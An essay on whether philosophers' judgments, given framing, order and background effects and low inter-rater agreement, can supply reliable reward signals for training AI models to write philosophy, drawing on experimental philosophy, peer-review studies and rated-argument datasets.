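De Cruz also cites experiments in which philosophers of religion who believed in God reacted more favourably to arguments for God's existence, and atheists rated arguments against it more highly. Religious beliefs may therefore still influence philosophers' judgments when a developer asks them to assess arguments instead of conclusions.

### Whether an origin is a reason for doubt

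A belief can have an accidental origin and still be reasonable. Someone who believes in evolution because she happened to have a good biology teacher has no reason to give it up. Philosophers therefore ask about a narrower class of influences, which they call irrelevant. Katia Vavova defines an irrelevant influence as one that affected your belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true, and De Cruz adopts this definition.

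Philosophical training is hard to place on either side of this line. A defender of Oxford can say that its students learned to recognise good arguments, so their education influenced them in the same way as the biology teacher did. But someone who studied biology at another good university would have learned about evolution too, whereas Cohen thought that Harvard students mostly learned to reject what Oxford taught about the analytic-synthetic distinction. Good training can't have led both groups to the truth about the distinction, and each group could use the same defence.

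Roger White, as De Cruz summarises him, compares beliefs that depend heavily on such accidents to beliefs produced by a pill. If you learned that you believed something only because you had taken a pill that makes people believe it or its opposite at random, it would be strange to stay confident. De Cruz links this comparison to a dispute about uniqueness, the claim that a given body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any question. If uniqueness is true and Oxford and Harvard students had the same evidence, at least one group was responding to it irrationally, and neither group could simply assume that the other was the irrational one.

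Permissivists, including Vavova and Miriam Schoenfield, reject uniqueness. They think people with different starting points can sometimes respond rationally to the same evidence in different ways, as scientists seem to do when they weigh conflicting results differently. A Harvard student and an Oxford student could then both be rational. But Schoenfield agrees that discovering an influence should sometimes reduce our confidence. De Cruz gives the example of an anxious voter who comes to believe that immigrants are swamping the country after a political campaign targets her with fake news. When she learns she was targeted, she ought to doubt the belief and check her sources.

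De Cruz, a moderate permissivist, thinks the comparison with pills goes too far. A pill would produce a single isolated belief, but religious and political beliefs develop through many influences and fit together with much else that a person thinks. It isn't clear how much this helps, because a set of connected beliefs can come from the same upbringing. A philosopher who learned theism, free will and a non-physical mind from the same teachers would find that these beliefs support one another, and a colleague who learned to reject all three would find the same about the opposite beliefs.

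Permissivism is also less useful to a developer than to philosophers. It may show that neither the Oxford student nor the Harvard student has been unreasonable, but a reward signal has to favour one of their answers.

Cohen could also compare the two sides' reasons. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* argues that he should lose confidence immediately if he thinks Harvard's reasons are just as good as Oxford's and that each side is merely more familiar with its own. If he has studied both sides carefully and still finds Oxford's reasons better, he has something to rely on besides where he studied. But he learned how to judge which reasons are better at Oxford.

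Cohen kept his radical egalitarian politics despite knowing how his upbringing had produced them. Boot, in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a reply with the same title as the lecture, argues that Cohen's argument against keeping such beliefs is fallacious. Boot is surely right that we can't refute a belief just by explaining its origin, since the cause of a belief may be quite different from the reasons for it. But someone deciding how far to trust a group of judges may have little other evidence. Suppose ten departments teach that a claim is true, ten equally good ones teach that it is false, and their students always adopt the local view. A developer who knows only that her judges came from these departments should expect a randomly chosen judge to be right half the time, however well each of them argues.

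If 18 of the 20 departments taught the same view, up to 90% of the students could be right. That agreement would be more reassuring if the departments had reached the view separately than if most of their staff had learned it from the same few advisors.

A developer can at least check whether her judges' backgrounds affect her data. She could record where they studied, who supervised them, and their religious and political views, then see whether their verdicts on disputed essays split along any of these lines. If the verdicts split by supervisor, she would know that the reward depended partly on whom she had hired, but she would still have to decide which supervisor's students to believe.

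## Testing philosophers for consistency

Suppose a philosopher reads two AI answers about death, A and B, and prefers A. A week later the developer shows her the same answers in the opposite order, and she prefers B. Unless the answers are equally good, one of her verdicts was wrong, and the developer can see this without knowing which answer is better. These tests can also expose errors that many philosophers share, which a developer would miss by only checking whether philosophers agree.

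### What a changed verdict proves

Suppose 100 philosophers each answer a yes/no question in two versions that differ only in wording, and 30 of them change their answer. Each of the 30 was right once and wrong once, so the group's 200 verdicts include at least 30 errors, an average error rate of at least 15%. In general, a group's average error rate is at least half its flip rate, the share of judges who change their verdict, just as two judges' average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. This holds whether the wording caused the change or the philosopher was just wavering. The true error rate could be much higher, because the other 70 could have been wrong both times.

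The calculation assumes that the question has a right answer and that the change in wording doesn't affect it. The second assumption can be hard to check. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, describes an experiment by Hitchcock and Knobe on judgments about what caused an event. Philosophers' answers depended as much as laypeople's on whether someone had broken a rule. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that this isn't a mistake, because sensitivity to broken rules is part of our ordinary concept of a cause.

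### The same choice in different words

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), changed how the options in a scenario were described, a difference that is much harder to defend as relevant. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving no one. Another version describes the same programmes by how many people would die. A second pair of scenarios concerned a nuclear accident.

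These are the shares who chose the gamble in the first scenario they read:

| | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other graduates | 83% | 43% |

Changing the wording shifted philosophers' answers by 47 percentage points and other graduates' by 40. The difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

Each philosopher read only one wording first, so we can't directly count how many would have answered differently with the other. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman assigned the wordings at random, so we can infer that at least about 47% would have. The philosophers' average error rate would then be at least 23.5%.

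As with the PhilPapers answers, we get a higher minimum error rate by using the fact that the same choice is right for everyone. If the gamble is right, 21% of philosophers were wrong with the "die" wording and 68% with the "saved" wording, an average of 44.5%. If the safe programme is right, the average is 55.5%. At best, then, philosophers did slightly better than the 50% error rate expected from choosing at random.

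Both programmes save 200 people on average, so some philosophers may have thought them equally good and picked one on impulse. If the programmes are equally good, neither choice is a mistake. The data would still mislead a developer who used only one wording, because she would record a large majority for or against the gamble depending on which wording she chose. Hiring more philosophers would only make her more confident in that result. If she gave each wording to half of the panel, about 55% of the whole panel would choose the gamble, and she could see that the panel had no strong preference.

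The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that such choices might be rational. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", which would make the safe programme look better in the first version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. The wording had less influence on the second scenario people read, and philosophers who knew about framing effects presumably understood that the numbers were exact.

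### The order of the cases

In their earlier *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers' moral judgments depend on which case they read first. Some cases were versions of the trolley problem. Others compared a drunk driver who kills someone with one who by luck does not, or snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups.

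The 2015 study repeated the trolley part. Participants rated actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Diverting a runaway boxcar onto a track with one person on it averaged 3.2 when participants read that case first, and 4.2 when they had just read about someone who pushes a person into the boxcar's path or drops them into it through a trapdoor. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations. Ratings of pushing changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

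People who had just condemned pushing seem to have judged diverting the boxcar more harshly to match. Among those who read about pushing first, 45% rated the two actions the same, compared with 24% of those who read about diverting first. A developer who checked only whether each philosopher treated similar cases alike would think the pushing-first group more consistent, although the order of the cases had produced much of that consistency.

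Order may also affect the principles philosophers accept. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means of saving others is worse than harming them as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after reading about diverting first, compared with 46% after reading about pushing first. The 2015 study did not replicate this difference, with figures of 59% and 62%. But in that study, 32% of philosophers who had read the trapdoor case thought it better to harm someone face to face than in a less personal way, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing.

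### Whether expertise or reflection helped

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether specialists, or people asked to think carefully, are less prone to these effects, as a developer might hope. They asked half of the participants to consider arguments on each side and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long (a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49), but the effects of wording and order were no smaller.

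Prior knowledge didn't make philosophers more consistent either. Of the philosophers, 77% already knew about the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had a stable opinion about them, and 20% considered themselves experts. None of these groups was less susceptible to order effects than other philosophers, and experts on framing were no less susceptible to framing effects.

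Professors who specialised in ethics were, if anything, more affected by the order of the cases. 26% of them gave the two trolley cases the same rating when diverting came first, and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the comparison included only 99 ethicists, so it doesn't establish that ethicists are more suggestible. But it gives a developer no reason to expect specialists to be more consistent.

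### Which effects have held up

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, found that philosophers at a conference judged moral cases differently depending on whether the person in the case was "you" or someone else. In one case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and the soldiers' captain offers to free nineteen if a foreign visitor shoots the other one. Among 62 philosophers, 36% of those who read the case with "you" as the visitor thought the visitor was morally obliged to shoot, compared with 9% of those who read it with "Jim". Undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, with 19% for "you" and 53% for "Jim". In a trolley case, 89% of another group of philosophers thought that "you" may divert the trolley, and 64% thought that "John" may.

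If the two versions of the first case had about equal numbers of readers, the philosophers' result depends on roughly eight people. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested for the effect in a larger study and found no significant difference among either philosophers or laypeople. They think the effect is probably not real, and another attempt to replicate it had also failed. Horvath is equally doubtful about a report that the smell of disinfectant affected philosophers' moral judgments, because similar experiments have generally failed to replicate.

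Horvath and Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople on four other effects. In one scenario, a man on a pier can save five swimmers by making a noise that diverts a shark, but the shark would then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that he should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated a version that ended with the fisherman being killed. The ending significantly affected laypeople's ratings but not ethicists'. A version of the disease scenario affected both groups, though it affected ethicists less according to the study's preprint, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements* (Wiegmann and Horvath, 2020). In the other three scenarios, they found no significant difference between the groups.

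Schwitzgebel asked in the comments on their article whether these advantages would remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. Wiegmann replied that only the disease-scenario advantage would, not the shark-scenario one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found no advantage for philosophers in the disease scenario, so the best-supported difference in one study did not appear in the other. Across all five scenarios, framing affected both ethicists and laypeople, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups.

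Other experiments also had mixed results. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020) asked participants about a case with two options, pushing a person in front of a train or doing nothing, and sometimes added four intermediate options. Horvath reports that seeing the longer list first made a significant difference to ethicists' views of the two original options, but not to laypeople's. In a study by Löhr (2019), philosophers were somewhat more consistent than laypeople about Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user a lifetime of happy but artificial experiences. Still, 29% of the philosophers contradicted themselves across different versions of the thought experiment.

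Personality is harder to test this way, because researchers can't change a philosopher's temperament and ask again. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) reports that a personality-related bias persists even in people with verified expertise on free will. Horvath identifies the trait as warmth, a part of extraversion, which was associated with compatibilist answers. Yaden and Anderson's later survey of philosophers found no significant link between extraversion and any view, but it did not measure warmth separately.

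Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that nobody can predict without experiments which biases philosophers will resist. A developer would have to test her own judges on the kinds of changes that occur in her data, such as changes in the order and phrasing of the answers.

### The expertise defence

Many of these experiments respond to the expertise defence, the claim that professional philosophers' trained judgments would be more reliable than students'. Some philosophers made this claim in reply to early studies of wording and order effects, which mostly tested students. Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* that these philosophers often compare philosophy with mathematics and physics, where laypeople's mistakes give us no reason to doubt the experts. Buckwalter compares the defence with Socrates' remark that the Athenians sent for builders when they had something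 to build.

Horvath points out that people usually acquire expertise through prompt, clear and reliable feedback on many cases. Builders get feedback when a wall falls down, and chess players get it from lost games, stronger players and computers. A philosopher who misjudges a trolley case finds out at most that her colleagues disagree. If she changes her judgment to match theirs, she could get better at predicting their judgments without becoming more accurate. She is even less likely to find out that the order of the cases influenced her.

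In chess, this kind of feedback produces very large differences in skill. A typical club player, rated 1800, would beat a master rated 2400 in only about 0.6% of games. Even so, Horvath cites a study in which the order of chess problems influenced masters, though not grandmasters. He suggests that people may become immune to order effects only as a by-product of extreme skill. That is a lot to infer from one study, but if he is right, philosophers are unlikely to be immune.

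Horvath also argues that if philosophers had anything like a chess master's skill, their verdicts would differ greatly from laypeople's. In one study, 84% of philosophers of language agreed with Saul Kripke about whom the name "Gödel" refers to, but so did 77% of laypeople. This argument seems weaker. A master and a beginner will agree about a chess position in which one side has lost its queen, and philosophers could agree with laypeople about easy cases but be much better at hard ones.

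Tobia and colleagues accept that philosophers could be more reliable than laypeople when no bias is affecting them. They ask for evidence of this but admit it is unclear what would count, because most of philosophers' preferred methods for checking moral judgments themselves rely on moral intuitions. The experiments mainly show that a philosophy PhD doesn't guarantee stable judgments. They leave open whether philosophers are better than laypeople overall.

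### Quick verdicts and slow work

The most serious objection to using these results against philosophy is that philosophers can work on a paper for months rather than 98 seconds, give arguments for their verdicts and publish them for others to criticise. Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen argue that even famous thought experiments depend on arguments rather than quick intuitions. One of their examples is Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, which describes people who have justified true beliefs but lack knowledge. Gettier supports his verdict by pointing out that one character's belief is true only by coincidence.

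Horvath finds this convincing and recommends that philosophers always argue for their verdicts, even when they have strong intuitions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also doubt that the order of the cases would change the verdicts of someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote classic papers on the trolley problem, but they have yet to find evidence of a level of expertise that reduces these effects.

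Evidence about slow judgments is scarce. Journal referees spend hours on a paper and still often disagree, but their disagreement doesn't show how often one referee would change her own verdict for an irrelevant reason. Some philosophers changed their answers to the trolley problem between 2009 and 2020, but they may have had good reasons.

One result suggests that philosophers' slow and quick judgments can differ. Suppose a driver looks at a real barn, unaware that all the other "barns" nearby are fakes. The textbook view is that he doesn't know he is looking at a barn. In 2016, Horvath and Wiegmann asked epistemologists, who specialise in knowledge, about similar cases. The epistemologists were sharply divided but on average leaned towards saying that the person does know. We can't tell from the survey whether years of published discussion corrected a tempting mistake or turned a few influential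 authors' verdicts into an orthodoxy.

Arguments may also change people's verdicts less than philosophers suppose. Horvath describes an experiment by Wysocki (2017) in which participants read a Gettier-style case about a stopped clock. Neither an argument that the person in the story had knowledge nor an argument that he lacked it significantly changed their judgments. If philosophers respond similarly, some of their published arguments may be rationalisations of verdicts they reached quickly. But reading a short argument in an experiment is very different from facing months of objections from colleagues.

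The Experimental Philosophy Blog (2026) announced in July that Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were running a study of philosophical expertise and philosophers' intuitions about thought experiments, so new results may come soon.

A developer could test whether order and framing still affect philosophers' judgments when they work slowly. She could write two versions of an essay that differ only in the order of the examples, or in whether it describes people as saved or left to die. She would randomly assign each philosopher one version and allow a week to write a full report. If the average verdicts on the two versions differed, working slowly would not have removed the effect. If they didn't, she would have some reason to pay for reports instead of quick comparisons. She would need a large panel, because with 30 philosophers per version, a difference of 20 percentage points in the share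 who recommend acceptance could easily be due to chance.

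## Whether philosophers agree more about arguments than conclusions

A philosopher who believes in God and one who doesn't can agree that the amount of suffering in the world is a strong argument against God's existence. If such agreement is common, a developer could avoid much of the disagreement in the PhilPapers surveys by asking philosophers to grade arguments instead of conclusions, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes.

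Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They want AI to get better at helping people with questions that have no accessible answer, and they think arguments about such questions are easier to judge than the answers, especially when the judge can see what an argument is replying to. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, and Bob replies either that it conflicts with our intuitions about trolley cases or that it breaks down when amounts of well-being are infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that both replies are sensible if Alice has not addressed them, even though they disagree about whether utilitarianism is true. They can also agree that the trolley reply threatens more of her view, and that the infinity reply hardly matters if she was only discussing finite cases.

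### The criticisms and their scores

The dataset consists of 442 short texts, called positions, and 951 criticisms of them. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Cooper and colleagues adapted most of the positions from books, magazines, blogs and online forums, and language models wrote about half of the criticisms. Raters score each criticism from 0 to 1 on several scales:

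| Scale | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the criticism refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the criticism claims is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |

They also score whether the criticism sticks to a single issue, and then give it an overall score.

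The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength. A product of 0.25 means that a reader who was certain of the position should be 75% confident in it after reading the criticism. The rater therefore has to imagine someone who found the position compelling, whatever she thinks of it herself. She also gives no credit for appeals to authority, so "Most philosophers reject dualism" gets a strength of zero as a criticism of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical.

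One position is that a moral conclusion can be derived from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One criticism is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This criticism fails because the premise only reports what she believes, and a person can report a moral belief without sharing it. Three raters gave it overall scores between 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, a language model from 2025, gave it 0.9. A better criticism is that the second premise is itself a moral claim, since it implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. The same raters gave this one between 0.95 and 1.

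### How closely the raters agreed

Cooper and colleagues measure agreement with a single figure, so we can't compare the scales directly. The figure is a weighted average of the differences between two raters' scores, with half the weight on the overall score and a fifth on the product of centrality and strength. They use the product because raters often can't tell whether a criticism is a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a major one.

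Emery Cooper, the lead author, rated nearly everything. Three other raters differed from her first ratings by an average of 0.139, 0.151 and 0.159. These differences may look small partly because some of the scales make agreement easy. In the examples Cooper and colleagues print, every criticism gets a score of 0 for dead weight and 1 for sticking to a single issue. If the raters differed only on the overall score and the product, an average of 0.139 would mean a difference of about 0.20 on those two.

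A separate test helps explain why they disagreed. Four raters each scored the same 52 criticisms, two others scored some of them, and the group then discussed their scores for seven or eight hours. They were to change a score only for reasons to do with the criticism, not just because others disagreed. Their scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. These differences are somewhat smaller than they would otherwise be because the average includes each person's own scores.

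Most of the large disagreements arose because raters had read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a criticism needs, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a criticism's conclusion was right still largely agreed about how strong the criticism was. A developer would hope for this result, but it is only one case.

Three large disagreements remained. One concerned the claim that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only active interference by others can. The critic compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removes their legs at birth, and finds it odd to say that only the second person is unfree to walk around. All four raters agreed about what this criticism was attacking and gave it a centrality of 1, but their scores for its strength, meaning how convincing they found it, ranged from 0.30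 to 0.83.

Another case concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions. The critic replies that people have a right to choose where they live. The raters had trouble deciding whether anyone making the proposal would already have taken that right into account, and their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

Some of the error was noise. Cooper's first scores for the test differed from the final average by 0.123. She then rechecked most of them before the discussion, and the difference fell to 0.077. She could also see language models' scores while rechecking, but thought they had helped much less than looking again. A developer could get a similar improvement fairly cheaply by asking each philosopher to recheck her scores after a few days.

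### How much depends on one person

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 criticisms. The other five raters gave only 512 ratings in total, many of them on the 52 test items, so at least 600 criticisms have a single rating, nearly always hers. At least 209 have two or more.

Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. People who work together on such a project may share ideas about what makes an argument good, as members of a philosophical school do. To learn whether philosophers in general agree about arguments, a developer would need raters from many departments and traditions.

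The way the team built the dataset could also have raised agreement. The long criticisms its members wrote are almost always strong, while those by language models are disproportionately weak. The raters normally couldn't see who had written a criticism, but they could often guess. Two raters who simply marked down anything that sounded like a language model would agree quite well, and an AI judge could learn to do the same.

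The main test of AI judges uses only Cooper's ratings. It checks whether a model, given two criticisms of the same position, picks the one Cooper rated higher. Mistakes count for more when her scores were further apart. On 856 pairs, the best model, GPT-5, had an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for choosing at random. This corresponds to a weighted error rate of about 23%, compared with 50% for random choices. Newer and larger models generally did better, but letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect this is because developers train such reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

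All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. But a high score would show only that a model had learned to agree with Cooper. She also rechecked the ratings where she differed most from the strongest AI judges. Even if all her changes were improvements, rechecking only those ratings would tend to move her scores closer to the models'.

### Counterexamples to definitions

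Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, studied a narrower kind of judgment, about counterexamples to definitions. A counterexample is a case that a definition, such as "a game is an activity done for fun", gets wrong. Drucker and Mahowald had Claude Opus 4.5 invent counterexamples to definitions of 20 everyday concepts and revise the definitions in response. Drucker (a philosopher), Mahowald (a linguist) and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 of the counterexamples.

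Pairs of raters agreed on only 57% to 78% of the counterexamples, even though the question was specific. The kappas ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 and averaged 0.27, which is higher than the 0.17 for journal referees but still low. The raters also scored each counterexample's importance from 1 to 5, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.42.

A yes/no verdict discards information that a five-point score keeps, so we can't conclude that the raters agreed more about importance. Suppose each rater's feelings about how good the counterexamples were followed a bell curve, and she accepted about the top third. A kappa of 0.27 for the verdicts would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.43 between two raters' feelings. On that assumption, they agreed about as much on whether a counterexample worked as on how much it mattered. The two judgments probably overlap, since a rater is unlikely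 to call a counterexample important if she thinks it fails.

The raters all agreed on some cases. For example, they accepted that a stressed professional poker player who isn't having fun is still playing a game. But they disagreed about a definition of accusing as saying that someone did something wrong. The proposed counterexample was a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample, one thought the definition handled the case correctly, and one thought the definition was ambiguous. To judge a counterexample, a rater has to decide what the definition means and whether the word applies to the case, and philosophers can disagree about both.

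Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the counterexamples, while the human raters accepted 32% on average. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a rater and the model, the model accepted the counterexample and the rater rejected it. A developer who replaced the raters with Opus 4.5 would therefore reward many counterexamples that the raters considered bad.

Drucker and Mahowald also had three other models take turns attacking and repairing definitions for 50 rounds. The definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95, but their accuracy, as rated by Opus 4.5, stopped improving after the second round. The models mostly answered objections by adding exceptions, which made the definitions longer without giving a better understanding of the concept. Rewarding an AI for answering objections one at a time could have the same effect on its philosophical essays.

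### Scores for separate qualities in other fields

If philosophers agree about arguments, we might also expect referees to agree more about a paper's reasoning than about its importance. Here too, the evidence comes from other subjects. Thelwall and Hołyst (2023), in *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?*, collected intraclass correlations from eight journals, mostly in psychology. These are simple averages of their figures, grouped by what the reviewers were scoring:

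| Quality | Figures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of earlier work | 6 | 0.36 |
| Methods and analysis | 15 | 0.24 |
| Originality | 3 | 0.22 |
| Interpretation and conclusions | 7 | 0.19 |
| Importance, interest or relevance | 13 | 0.18 |

Reviewers agreed most about whether a paper covered earlier work, which they can largely check. They agreed much less about whether the authors had interpreted their results properly, and hardly more than they did about the paper's importance. This counts against the hope that experts can agree about reasoning while disagreeing about everything else. The journals used different wordings and received different mixtures of papers, so small differences between the averages mean little. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) urges similar caution about a study that found no reliability among reviewers of grant proposals, because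 the study included only top-quality proposals.

Experts in theoretical physics can often follow a whole paper, which should make it easier for them to agree about its rigour. Thelwall and Hołyst compared the first two reviewers' scores for about 500 theoretical articles submitted to the journal SciPost Physics. The correlations were 0.40 for rigour, 0.39 for significance and 0.36 for originality. The margins of error overlap, so there is no sign that the physicists agreed more about rigour. Judging from the reviews, they seem to have sometimes disagreed about which assumptions were valid, as philosophers often do.

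A single reviewer's scores for significance and originality had a correlation of 0.63, well above the agreement between two reviewers on either quality. Original physics may tend to be significant, but the reviewer's general impression of the paper may also have affected both scores.

Agreement can be much higher when the questions are very specific. In one study that Thelwall and Hołyst describe, nine judges assessed 36 review articles in the health sciences. Their intraclass correlation was 0.87 on whether the authors had reported how they searched for studies, but 0.40 on whether the data supported the conclusions. In philosophy, judges would probably agree about whether an essay on death mentions Epicurus's argument. It is harder to judge whether the essay answers the argument, but the developer has more reason to ask that question.

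### When people like the conclusion

Even a very specific question about an argument may not keep people's opinions of the conclusion out of their answers. Psychologists call this belief bias. In a well-known 1983 study, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether the conclusions of short arguments followed logically from the premises. These are the shares of arguments that the participants accepted:

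| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 89% | 56% |
| **Invalid argument** | 71% | 10% |

People accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions more often than valid arguments for unbelievable ones. Philosophers trained in logic would presumably do better on arguments a few lines long, but published philosophical arguments are rarely that short or explicit. Philosophers of religion in experiments De Cruz cites also reacted more favourably to arguments for their own side.

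Similarly, Cooper and colleagues noticed that their own intuitions influenced their scores when a criticism relied on an imagined example, even though they tried to allow for what other people would find intuitive. Such intuitions are often closely related to which conclusion a person accepts. The group found that differences in intuition caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation, though the effect might be larger among raters with more varied views.

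Philosophers are sometimes right to let an argument's conclusion affect their verdict on it. If a philosopher is confident that the conclusion is false and sees that it follows from the premises, she has good reason to think that a premise is false. But her view of the conclusion has no bearing on whether it follows, so the developer should ask about the inference and the premises separately. The developer could also test the judges with pairs of essays that have the same structure and the same planted mistake but argue for opposite conclusions. If atheists found the mistake more often in the essay that defends belief in God, and theists found it more often in the other, the developer would know that the judges' opinions were affecting the data.

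### Local and global judgments

Some judgments about a piece of philosophy are local, in that they concern a particular step or passage, such as whether an inference is valid or whether the author has misread an opponent or missed an objection. Other judgments are global, such as whether the work is important or deep. The philosopher Kathryn Norlock makes a related distinction in *Referees when is an objection grounds for rejection* (Norlock, 2016). She argues that flaws in how a paper proceeds are a good reason to reject it, even if its ideas are promising, but that objections to the ideas themselves come closer to being reasons to publish, so that others can argue against those ideas in public.

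The evidence that philosophers agree is strongest when they judge whether an explicitly stated inference is valid, as in the Aunt Dahlia example. Technical parts of philosophy may have more cases like this. In a discussion on Daily Nous, David Wallace said he probably rejects 75% of the papers he reviews, mostly because of a technical error that invalidates them, and suggested that this might be specific to some subfields.

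The raters of the 951 criticisms resolved most of their differences of interpretation by talking, but these differences were also among the hardest to settle. A developer who collects verdicts without letting the raters discuss them would record many disagreements that they could have resolved in an hour's conversation.

Two philosophers can easily agree that an essay doesn't mention an objection but disagree about whether it needed to. Another referee in the Daily Nous discussion had rejected almost all of roughly 50 papers, often for failing to address obvious objections. Someone replied that these objections might not seem obvious to other people.

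There is little evidence that philosophers agree about importance or depth, and some evidence that their standards are unusual. For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont studied multidisciplinary panels that award research grants and fellowships. She reports that philosophy was a problem for these panels. Members from other fields found philosophers' proposals hard to evaluate and complained that philosophers didn't explain why their work mattered, while some philosophers doubted that outsiders were qualified to judge it. Lamont's study can't show how far philosophers agree with one another, but it suggests that a philosopher's view of what is important depends heavily on her discipline. A reward model would learn that view along with any real insight.

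### Asking referees different questions

A developer can separate local and global judgments by changing what she asks. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, has proposed questions that would do much of this. Daily Nous reprints them, and they can be summarised as follows:

1. What is interesting and original about the paper, and how important is it?
2. Does it contain any egregious errors or oversights?
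3. How cogent are its main arguments? Would most other experts agree with your verdict? How likely is it that a reasonable, well-informed reader who hasn't made up her mind would become more or less confident after reading it?
4. Compared with other recent papers in the journal, how likely is it to be widely cited, taught to graduate students, reshape the debate, or still be remembered in a hundred years?

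Suppose an atheist is judging an argument that the universe must have a designer. If the developer asks her how cogent it is, she may give it a low score because she rejects a premise. If the developer instead asks her how it would affect an undecided reader, she might admit that it would make that reader somewhat more confident that God exists. A theist could easily give the same answer. The strength scale for the 951 criticisms is similar, since raters also consider someone else's confidence instead of their own.

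It would take an experiment to find out whether these proposed questions increase agreement. The developer could randomly assign half of her philosophers the question about cogency and the other half the question about an undecided reader, then compare how much the philosophers in each half agree with one another. Higher agreement wouldn't necessarily mean the answers were more accurate. Philosophers can be badly wrong when they predict other people's reactions, as many were when they guessed the results of the PhilPapers survey, and bad arguments can persuade undecided readers.

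Chappell considers the first and fourth questions the most important for deciding whether to publish a paper. Both are also global, so philosophers may well disagree about them. Some answers to the fourth can be checked later, however. A developer could ask philosophers about papers from 2010 without telling them how the papers were received, then compare their answers with citations and reading lists. But a paper can be influential because it suited the fashion of the time, so the developer would partly be selecting judges who are good at predicting fashions.

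Sydney Penner, another participant in the discussion, explains why referees may concentrate on faults even if they don't expect a good paper to be free of objections. He can often find an objection knowing little beyond the paper itself, so he is usually confident that the objection has merit. But he can't judge a paper's originality without knowing what other people have written. He has often found a paper illuminating and later discovered that many others had said much the same thing.

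A developer could ask only philosophers who know the literature well to judge originality, but she would still have to decide how much each answer counts towards the reward. If she gives most weight to the questions philosophers agree on most, a dull essay with no mistakes could easily score higher than a flawed essay with an important new idea.

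## Combining judgments when errors are shared

A developer who can't tell which philosophers are right might hope that the majority of a large panel will be. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved in 1785 that a large panel's majority is likely to be right under certain conditions. The judges vote on a yes/no question with a right answer. Each judge must be more likely than not to get it right (competence), and one judge's mistakes must be unrelated to another's (independence). If all the judges are equally competent, the probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the panel and approaches certainty.

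If each judge is independently right 60% of the time, the majority of a panel of five is right 68% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 is right 98% of the time. But if the larger panel is divided into five schools of roughly equal size, each school is independently right 60% of the time, and every philosopher votes with her school, then the majority is right only when at least three schools are, which happens 68% of the time. Adding more philosophers from the same schools would not raise that figure.

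### How many judges a panel is worth

The effective number of judges measures this loss. Suppose each of n judges gives a score that contains some error. If the errors are independent, averaging divides their variance by n. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times larger than that, because each judge's error overlaps with those of the n − 1 others. The panel is therefore worth only

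n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges.

| Judges hired | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
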